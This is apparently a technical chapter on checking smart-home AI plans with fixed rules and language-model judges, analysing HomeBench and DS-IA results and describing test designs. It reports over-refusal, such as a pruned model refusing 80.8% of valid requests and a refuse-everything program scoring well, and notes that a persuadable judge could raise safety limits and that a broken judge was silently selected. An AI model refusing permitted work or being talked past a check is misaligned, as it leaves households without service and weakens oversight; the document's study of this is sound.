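Using rules first works badly if the rules are poor. On the 189 new actions, a cascade in which the judge could only make the rules' verdicts stricter scored about 78%, compared with about 85% for the judge alone. The rules wrongly flagged 22.4% of the harmless actions, and the judge could not remove those flags. Chenglin Yang therefore recommends letting the judge lead when the actions differ from those the rules were written for.

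Wahi takes the opposite position, that a judge's approval should never override a refusal by a fixed check. In Wahi's system, a change to an agent's instructions has to pass the fixed checks before a judge sees it. Over about 50 rounds, the system rejected or reversed 13 changes, three of which would have told the agent to read files or run commands. These numbers don't show how often the judge would have approved a change that the checks rejected, so the argument rests more on the judge failures Wahi observed than on a test of the rule.

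In a home, Wahi's position is safer. Many of AgentTrust's rules are guesses about which text looks dangerous, and a good judge can sometimes make a better guess. But a judge's approval can't add a dehumidifier to a kitchen that has none. If the home record omits one by mistake, the remedy is to refresh the record and repeat the check. If the judge could override a limit such as the oven's 220 °C, anyone who could persuade the judge could raise it. A person can change a bad limit in the rule file, where the change is visible and applies to every later request.

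The order matters too. DS-IA puts its judge first, so no rule can correct a mistaken refusal.

### Putting a judge behind the cascade

In a home, the verifier needs a way to detect when its rules aren't enough to judge a plan. The old command templates can help. If the user says "turn on the bedroom lights", a template can translate the sentence into a step without a language model. If the planner produced the same step, a learned judge would add little. If no template matches, as with "guard the home", the judge should check the plan.

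```python
def decide(step, request, home, gate):
    problem = first_failed_check(step, home)
    if problem:
        return "refuse", problem
    if step in steps_from_templates(request):
        return "run", None
    opinion = ask_judge(request, step, home)
    if opinion is None:
        return "ask user", "the judge gave no usable answer"
    if opinion.objects and opinion.confidence >= gate:
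        return "ask user", opinion.reason
    return "run", None
```

Steps that fail a rule never reach the judge, so it can't approve them. It also can't remove a confirmation that the rule file requires, so if this function returns "run" for a step that unlocks the front door, the system still has to ask the user. When steps depend on each other, the judge should also receive the rest of the plan, because a good step can look pointless in isolation.

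`ask_judge` must return nothing if the connection fails, the reply takes too long, or the text doesn't have the expected form. Returning a default answer instead can hide the failure. In an early version of Wahi's system, a faulty change deleted the judge's scoring guide, and the judge's replies no longer contained any scores. The code silently replaced each missing score with a 3 out of 5. Because 3 was close to the average human score, the measured error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the system selected the broken judge as the best one. In a home, a default of "no objection" could similarly hide for weeks that the judge had stopped working.

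If the system asks the user whenever the judge is unavailable, an internet outage could lead to dozens of questions. The system should always be able to turn off the oven without waiting for a judge. The builder can also let harmless functions such as dimming a lamp run without one, and have the system ask only about functions where a mistake matters.

Reusing saved verdicts avoids calling the judge again, but it risks approving the wrong action. Chenglin Yang tried reusing the verdict from the most similar earlier action. When the right verdict depended on intent, this method gave it only about 58% of the time, because a harmless action and a dangerous one can look nearly identical. For example, the judge might correctly approve setting the study-room dehumidifiers to 0. If the system saved that verdict under the step alone, it would approve the same step again when the user had asked for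 the store room. The system should reuse a verdict only when the request, step and relevant device states are the same.

Turning repeated objections into rules is safer. In Chenglin Yang's simulation, the system wrote new rules from the judge's verdicts on actions with a fixed, recognisable pattern, and the share of actions that needed a judge fell from 50% to 44%. In a home, the judge might object several times to heating above 25 °C while everyone is out. The system could then suggest a thermostat rule, and once someone in the household approved it, the cascade would enforce it without calling the judge again. RoboSafe stores the conditions its model writes without this approval.

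## Testing a verifier

Rules and learned judges both make mistakes, so a builder has to measure how many bad steps the finished system stops and how many good ones it refuses. The main published figures for a cascade come from HomeBench, where DS-IA raised the share of requests that a small language model got completely right from 29.98% to 58.56%. Almost all of that gain comes from refusing impossible requests, and no published run shows how much of the gain the cascade produced.

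### What HomeBench measures

Li and colleagues released HomeBench in May 2025. It contains 100 simulated homes with at least 47 devices each, and more than 170,000 instructions, a tenth of which form the test set. To write an instruction, they started from a device command and had GPT-3.5 phrase it as a request. For an impossible request, they started from a command for a device that the room lacks, or for a function that the device lacks. They made longer requests by drawing several commands at random. This gives five types, shown here with examples from the example home:

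| Type | Example | Number in the test set |
|---|---|---|
| Valid, one device | Turn on the bedroom reading lamp | 6,187 |
| Invalid, one device | Turn on the kitchen dehumidifier | 6,765 |
| Valid, several devices | Turn on the bedroom reading lamp and lock the front door | 245 |
| Invalid, several devices | Turn on the kitchen dehumidifier and dim the bedroom lamp | 97 |
| Mixed | Switch on the bedroom lamp, start the kitchen dehumidifier and lock the front door | 4,072 |

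63% of the test requests contain something impossible. Li and colleagues justify this mix with general arguments about how people give commands, not with household records.

They score answers in two ways. *Exact match*, which they call success rate, counts an answer only if every operation in it is right. *F1* gives partial credit. It combines precision *P*, the share of the planner's operations that are correct, with recall *R*, the share of the expected operations that the planner produced:

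F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

For the mixed request in the table, the expected answer is the lamp command, an error marker and the lock command. If the planner uses the bedroom dehumidifier instead of writing the marker, two of its three operations are correct, so *P*, *R* and F1 are all 0.67. If it writes only the lamp and lock commands, *P* is 1, *R* is 0.67 and F1 is 0.80. If it writes the marker but unlocks the front door, F1 is 0.67 again, because the score doesn't weight mistakes by the harm they do. All three answers score zero on exact match.

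Exact match is a harsh measure for long requests. Mixed requests contain 6.2 operations on average, so a planner with an independent 80% chance of getting each operation right gets only about a quarter of these requests entirely right (0.8^6.2 ≈ 0.25).

HomeBench's impossible requests contain exactly the faults that the device and function checks look for. HomeBench has no cases involving an oven set to 900 °C, a child's tablet, a dehumidifier that someone has moved or a dangerous combination of chemicals. *SCENIC* (Hu, Lang and Mai, 2026) compares smart-home tests and notes that HomeBench also lacks indirect requests such as "make it cozy in here". A high score is therefore weak evidence that a verifier can handle any of these cases.

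A correctly written cascade can change the exact-match score only when the request is impossible and the planner names the missing device. The cascade then replaces the step with the error marker that HomeBench expects, which makes a wrong answer right. If the planner substitutes a real device, the cascade passes the step and the answer stays wrong. When the request is valid, the correct steps use devices that exist, so the cascade passes them, and blocking a wrong step still leaves the answer wrong.

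A program that refused every request by returning the same error marker would also score well. It would get all the invalid single-device requests right, which make up 39% of the test set. It would score higher than 15 of the 26 results in Li and colleagues' table, which covers 13 models with and without examples in the prompt.

Real models can drift towards refusing everything. In *What Breaks Under Pruning in Smart Homes, and When?*, Amazon researchers removed parts of language models to make them cheaper to run, retrained them on smart-home data and tested them on HomeBench. After one method had removed half of Qwen3-4B, the model withheld action on 99.9% of impossible requests, but it also refused 80.8% of the requests it should have carried out, up from 7.7% before pruning. It would have scored almost perfectly on a test that contained only impossible requests.

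### Where DS-IA's gain comes from

Jin and colleagues compared DS-IA with few-shot prompting, whose prompt contains the home record and four worked examples. Both use Qwen2.5-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters, as the planner. For each type, the last column below multiplies the difference between the two exact-match scores by the type's share of HomeBench's test set.

| Type | Share | Few-shot | DS-IA | Effect on the overall score |
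|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, one device | 35.6% | 66.96% | 50.40% | −5.9 points |
| Invalid, one device | 39.0% | 14.07% | 87.04% | +28.4 points |
| Valid, several devices | 1.4% | 37.55% | 50.00% | +0.2 points |
| Invalid, several devices | 0.6% | 0.00% | 38.46% | +0.2 points |
| Mixed | 23.4% | 0.49% | 24.49% | +5.6 points |
| All | 100% | 29.98% | 58.56% | +28.6 points |

The gain on mixed requests nearly cancels the loss on valid single requests, so almost all of the net change comes from refusing invalid single requests.

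The overall result therefore depends on how often people ask for impossible things. Let *q* be the share of impossible requests among those for a single device. DS-IA gets more of these requests right than few-shot prompting only if

72.97 × *q* > 16.56 × (1 − *q*)

which means that *q* has to exceed about 18%. It seems unlikely that a household asks for a missing device or function in almost one request out of five. If the true figure were 5%, few-shot prompting would get 64% of single-device requests right and DS-IA 52%. This calculation gives every mistake the same weight, though, and a household may prefer several refusals to one heater that comes on in the wrong room.

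The loss on valid requests probably doesn't come from the cascade, because every correct step passes all three levels if the home record is correct. The first stage may have rejected some valid requests, or its reasoning may have misled the planner. The cascade could cause part of the loss only if its code were stricter than the published formulas, for example if it rejected "guest_bedroom" because the record has "guest_room".

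### Runs that are missing

All twelve figures in Jin and colleagues' few-shot row match those in Li and colleagues' row for Qwen2.5-7B. Jin and colleagues probably copied the row instead of running the baseline themselves. If so, the baseline and their own system may differ in prompts and software as well as in design.

Jin and colleagues also seem to have tested DS-IA on fewer requests than are in HomeBench's full test set. DS-IA scored 50.00% on valid requests for several devices, but the full set has 245 of these, and no whole number out of 245 comes to 50.00%. It scored 38.46% on invalid requests for several devices, which matches 5 out of 13 but no whole number out of the full set's 97. They describe HomeBench as having 2,500 instructions, and a representative sample of that size would contain about 14 invalid requests for several devices. The mix of types must have been close to the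 full test set's, because weighting DS-IA's scores by the shares above gives 58.5%. But the score for invalid requests for several devices is probably based on 13 cases.

Jin and colleagues removed only the first stage, so it is unclear whether the jump from 14.07% on invalid single requests comes mostly from the cascade or from the planner's prompt. The most useful comparison would be a run with only the cascade switched off. They list a public repository with the code, home snapshots and evaluation scripts, so someone could do that run and settle the question.

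The row for SAGE probably contains an error. Its overall exact match is 1.77%, the same as its score on mixed requests. But SAGE got 48.63% of valid single requests and 29.84% of invalid single ones right, and weighting its scores by type gives an overall score of about 29.5%, nearly the same as few-shot prompting. Jin and colleagues attribute the 1.77% to SAGE continually searching for devices that don't exist, but they probably copied the mixed-request score by mistake.

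### Better planners without a verifier

Li and colleagues' own results show that a stronger planner can match DS-IA without any verifier. All the models without a verifier below had four examples in the prompt:

| Planner | Verifier | Valid, one device | Invalid, one device | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B in DS-IA | yes | 50.40% | 87.04% | 58.56% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | no | 77.24% | 69.33% | 56.44% |
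| GPT-4o | no | 74.25% | 87.10% | 66.85% |
| o3-mini | no | 83.77% | 88.36% | 74.44% |

GPT-4o rejected as many invalid single requests as DS-IA and got far more of the valid ones right. Li and colleagues also retrained Qwen2.5-7B, the model inside DS-IA, on HomeBench's training set. The retrained model beat GPT-4o on every type of request and scored above 80% on both single-device types. However, the training set contains almost 139,000 instructions made in the same way as the test instructions, which gave the model an advantage it might not have in a real home.

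A verifier is still useful despite these figures. o3-mini failed on 11.64% of invalid single requests, and a cascade would fix every failure in which o3-mini named the missing device. But the benefit depends on the planner, so a builder has to measure it with the planner that the home will use.

The prompt also affects the score. Without examples, o3-mini scored 27.66% overall. GPT-4o without examples scored 0% on invalid requests for several devices, a result that Li and colleagues highlight in their summary. Its F1 on the same requests was 55.19%, which suggests that it refused most of them but wrote one error marker per request, whereas HomeBench requires one per operation. (One marker for every such request would give an F1 of about 61%.) The difference wouldn't matter to a household, so the builder should decide before testing which forms of refusal count as correct.

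More recent work with HomeBench uses other selections of requests, so its results are hard to compare with the 74.44%. In *CoEvo-RSI*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026) repeatedly improved a small model together with the software around it. On 245 valid requests for several devices, their system beat GLM-5.3, a much larger model, by 4.90 percentage points, or 12 requests. Since all 245 requests are valid, a cascade couldn't have changed the result.

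*Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents* (Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez, 2026) tested newer planners, including GPT-5-mini and Grok-4-fast, on 250 requests drawn at random from what it describes as HomeBench's 4,414 mixed requests. But 4,414 is the total number of HomeBench test requests that involve several devices (4,072 + 245 + 97), so the sample probably also includes wholly valid and wholly impossible requests. Its scores aren't comparable with HomeBench's scores for mixed requests.

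As planners improve, a cascade may be able to catch a smaller share of their faults. According to *SMH-Bench*, the strongest models now do well on explicit commands but still have trouble with scheduling, ambiguous requests and personal preferences, especially in large homes.

### The 50 SAGE tasks

Jin and colleagues also used the test set that Rivkin and colleagues wrote for SAGE. It has 50 tasks in a home with two televisions, a fridge, a dishwasher and four lights. Most tasks pass or fail based on the final state of the devices. When the task is to answer a question, a language model checks whether the answer contains the expected fact. The tasks are much vaguer than HomeBench's. For example, the user may refer to "the light by the piano" or want the lights to come on when the television goes off.

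DS-IA completed 71.43% of clear tasks without asking an unnecessary question, and SAGE completed 42.86%. These rates are consistent with 30 successes for DS-IA and 18 for SAGE on 42 clear tasks. Both systems scored 75% on ambiguous tasks, which is consistent with six successes each on eight tasks.

With so few tasks, chance can strongly affect the scores. A *Wilson interval* is the range of true rates compatible with an observed count, usually at 95% confidence. It runs from 29% to 58% for 18 out of 42, and from 56% to 83% for 30 out of 42. DS-IA's advantage on clear tasks is therefore probably real, but its size is very uncertain. For six out of eight, the interval runs from 41% to 93%, so the equal scores on ambiguous tasks are no evidence that the two systems are equally good at deciding when to ask.

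The comparison may also be unfair to SAGE. Rivkin and colleagues switched off SAGE's question tool for their tests because nobody was there to answer, and they had noticed that the tool could make the system overcautious. Jin and colleagues switched it on. They used GPT-4o-mini and describe this as matching the original settings, but that model isn't among the five that Rivkin and colleagues list in their 2023 paper.

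The results by category are even weaker evidence. On tasks that require identifying a device from a description, SAGE scored 46.15% and DS-IA 69.44%. No number of tasks up to 50 can produce both percentages, so the two systems can't have been tested on the same set. On tasks that require waiting for a condition, such as the television going off, SAGE scored 25% and DS-IA 100%. Jin and colleagues credit the cascade for this improvement, but checking rooms, devices and functions doesn't help a system wait for a condition.

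### Testing the rules without a planner

A builder can test most of the verifier without a language model by writing the plan steps directly. These tests are quick, cost nothing and give the same result every time.

Each rule needs tests on both sides of its limits. These cases test the oven's temperature rule with the `check_rule` function from the section on values and permissions:

```python
cases = [
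    ({"value": 50, "unit": "celsius"}, True),
    ({"value": 220, "unit": "celsius"}, True),
    ({"value": 49, "unit": "celsius"}, False),
    ({"value": 221, "unit": "celsius"}, False),
    ({"value": float("nan"), "unit": "celsius"}, False),
    ({"value": "hot", "unit": "celsius"}, False),
    ({"value": 200, "unit": "fahrenheit"}, False),
    ({"unit": "celsius"}, False),
]
for parameters, should_pass in cases:
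    step = Step("kitchen", "oven", "set_temperature", parameters)
    passed = check_rule(step, oven_rule, {"oven.heat"}) == "pass"
    assert passed == should_pass, parameters
```

Running the same cases without the permission "oven.heat" should make all of them fail. To find gaps in the tests, the builder can disable one rule at a time and check that at least one test then fails. A test for whether the type check wrongly accepts "true" as the number 1 has to use the lamp, whose range starts at 0. The same test on the oven would miss the error, because 1 is below the oven's minimum and would be rejected anyway.

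*Seeded faults* are correct steps that the tester has deliberately spoiled, as Ghafouri did with medical orders. Since the tester knows what is wrong with each one, nobody has to judge the results by hand. Hu and colleagues' training data contains two kinds of spoiled request, and both are useful here. One kind breaks the home's rules, such as a function that the device doesn't have. The other is a perfectly valid command that differs from what the user wanted. This function produces both kinds:

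```python
from dataclasses import replace

def seeded_faults(step, home, rooms, devices, functions):
    here = home.rooms[step.room].devices
    for room in rooms - set(home.rooms):
        yield "missing room", replace(step, room=room)
    for device in devices - set(here):
        yield "missing device", replace(step, device=device)
    for function in functions - set(here[step.device].functions):
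        yield "missing function", replace(step, function=function)
    for name, room in home.rooms.items():
        twin = room.devices.get(step.device)
        if name != step.room and twin and step.function in twin.functions:
            yield "wrong room", replace(step, room=name)
```

The last three arguments are sets of common names for rooms, devices and functions, including some that this home lacks. For the step that turns on the bedroom reading lamp, the function produces steps such as "cellar, reading lamp, turn on" and "living room, reading lamp, turn on".

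The three basic checks must stop every step with a missing room, device or function, and any that gets through is a bug. But they will pass every step that targets a real device in the wrong room, because the room, device and function all exist. To test a learned judge or a check that compares the plan with the user's words, the tester has to store the original request with each fault.

### Counting false rejections

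Testing also requires a separate set of valid requests, because a verifier that refuses everything passes every test with a seeded fault. The best source is the household's command history, which contains the names and habits that cause trouble, such as "lounge" for the living room, a brightness written as text, or a request to set a lamp to 50% when it is off.

A person should write the expected result from the request, without looking at the rule file. Hewitt's answer key left out whatever her rules forbade, so a bad rule couldn't show up as an error. The log should also record which component refused. Otherwise, a builder who sees a drop like DS-IA's on valid requests can't tell whether to repair the screening model, the planner or a rule.

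Establishing a low false rejection rate takes many valid requests. If the verifier rejects none of *n* valid requests, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*. After 300 valid requests with no false rejections, the rate could still be 1%, which means one false rejection every five days in a home with 20 valid commands a day.

The tester should also count unwanted changes to devices. *AdaHome* (2026) compares home assistants built on small language models. One of them, Harmony, had a false-positive rate of 37.8% on direct commands because it overinterpreted plain instructions and activated extra devices. A score based only on the requested device would not include these errors.

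### Stale records and dangerous combinations

To test how the verifier handles a stale record, the tester changes the simulated home without updating the verifier's copy. For example, the tester moves the dehumidifier to the kitchen, removes the oven, adds a lamp, and has the parents withdraw a permission. The tester has to score the verifier by what the devices did, because the verifier's log will look normal. Some tests should change the home between the check and the command, such as by opening the front door after the verifier has approved locking it.

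HomeBench can't supply such cases, and Seo and colleagues note that earlier smart-home tests treat the home as static. Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez used Claude Opus 4.7 to generate 50 cases about recovering from failures, then checked each one by hand. The cases fall into ten categories, including power cuts, lost network connections, sensors that disagree and automations that stop halfway. They test whether a planner responds well, but their categories are also a useful list of conditions under which to run a verifier.

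Dangerous combinations are best tested with pairs of plans that differ in one step. In one plan, the robot adds hypochlorite to a beaker that contains acid. In the other, it washes the beaker first. If the verifier stops both plans, its rule is too broad, and if it passes both, it has no working rule. Another pair can test lighting a burner with the fan on and with the fan missing from the record, and a third can test leaving an oven on for one hour and for three.

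### Running with the verifier off

The tests so far show whether the rules work, but not how much they help with the mistakes a particular planner makes. To measure this, the tester gives the planner a set of requests, saves its draft plans, and works out what each plan would do with and without the verifier. Because both results come from the same drafts, the planner's randomness can't cause a difference between them. Switching off one check at a time then shows which checks contribute.

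If the verifier sends errors back to the planner, testing requires live runs, preferably several for each request, because the planner will write new drafts that aren't among the saved ones. The Amazon researchers ran an unpruned model three times on HomeBench with some randomness in its output. The model was right in some runs and wrong in others for 24.1% of valid requests with several devices, 18.4% of mixed requests and 7.1% of impossible ones.

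The table below shows how the results might look for one home. *All its numbers are invented.* Every case in the first three rows contains a seeded fault. The next two rows use a planner's saved drafts. Half of the cases in the last two rows are harmless.

| Test | Cases | Bad cases that reach a device, verifier off | Bad cases that reach a device, verifier on | Good cases that the verifier refuses |
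|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing room, device or function | 300 | 300 | 0 | – |
| Wrong value, unit or permission | 200 | 200 | 3 | – |
| Real device in the wrong room | 100 | 100 | 14 | – |
| Valid requests | 480 | 40 | 34 | 5 of 440 |
| Impossible requests | 200 | 72 | 22 | – |
| Stale record | 60 | 30 | 24 | 2 of 30 |
| Combinations of steps | 80 | 40 | 6 | 3 of 40 |

The three wrong values are bugs, and the builder should fix them before going on. The 14 steps in the wrong room passed the check against the user's words, perhaps because those requests didn't name a room. On impossible requests, the verifier stopped 50 of the 72 bad drafts. Since it stops every step that names something missing, the other 22 must substitute something that exists, and more existence checks won't catch them. With a stale record, the verifier fails in 24 of 30 cases, so keeping the record fresh would help more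 than adding another rule.

It is better to convert the results into counts for a typical month than to add up the rows. A total would depend on how many cases of each kind the tester happened to write, which is also the problem with HomeBench. If this household makes 1,000 requests and 40 of them are impossible, the verifier would stop about 12 bad plans among the valid requests and 10 among the impossible ones, and it would refuse about 10 good plans. The Wilson interval for 5 refusals out of 440 is 0.5% to 2.6%, so the real number of wrong refusals could be from 4 to 23.

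The builder should make a separate table of test results for each kind of device, because how many refusals of valid plans are acceptable depends on the device. Ten such refusals for lamps would be a reason to loosen the lamp rules or add aliases, even if the same verifier had kept the oven from coming on in an empty house.
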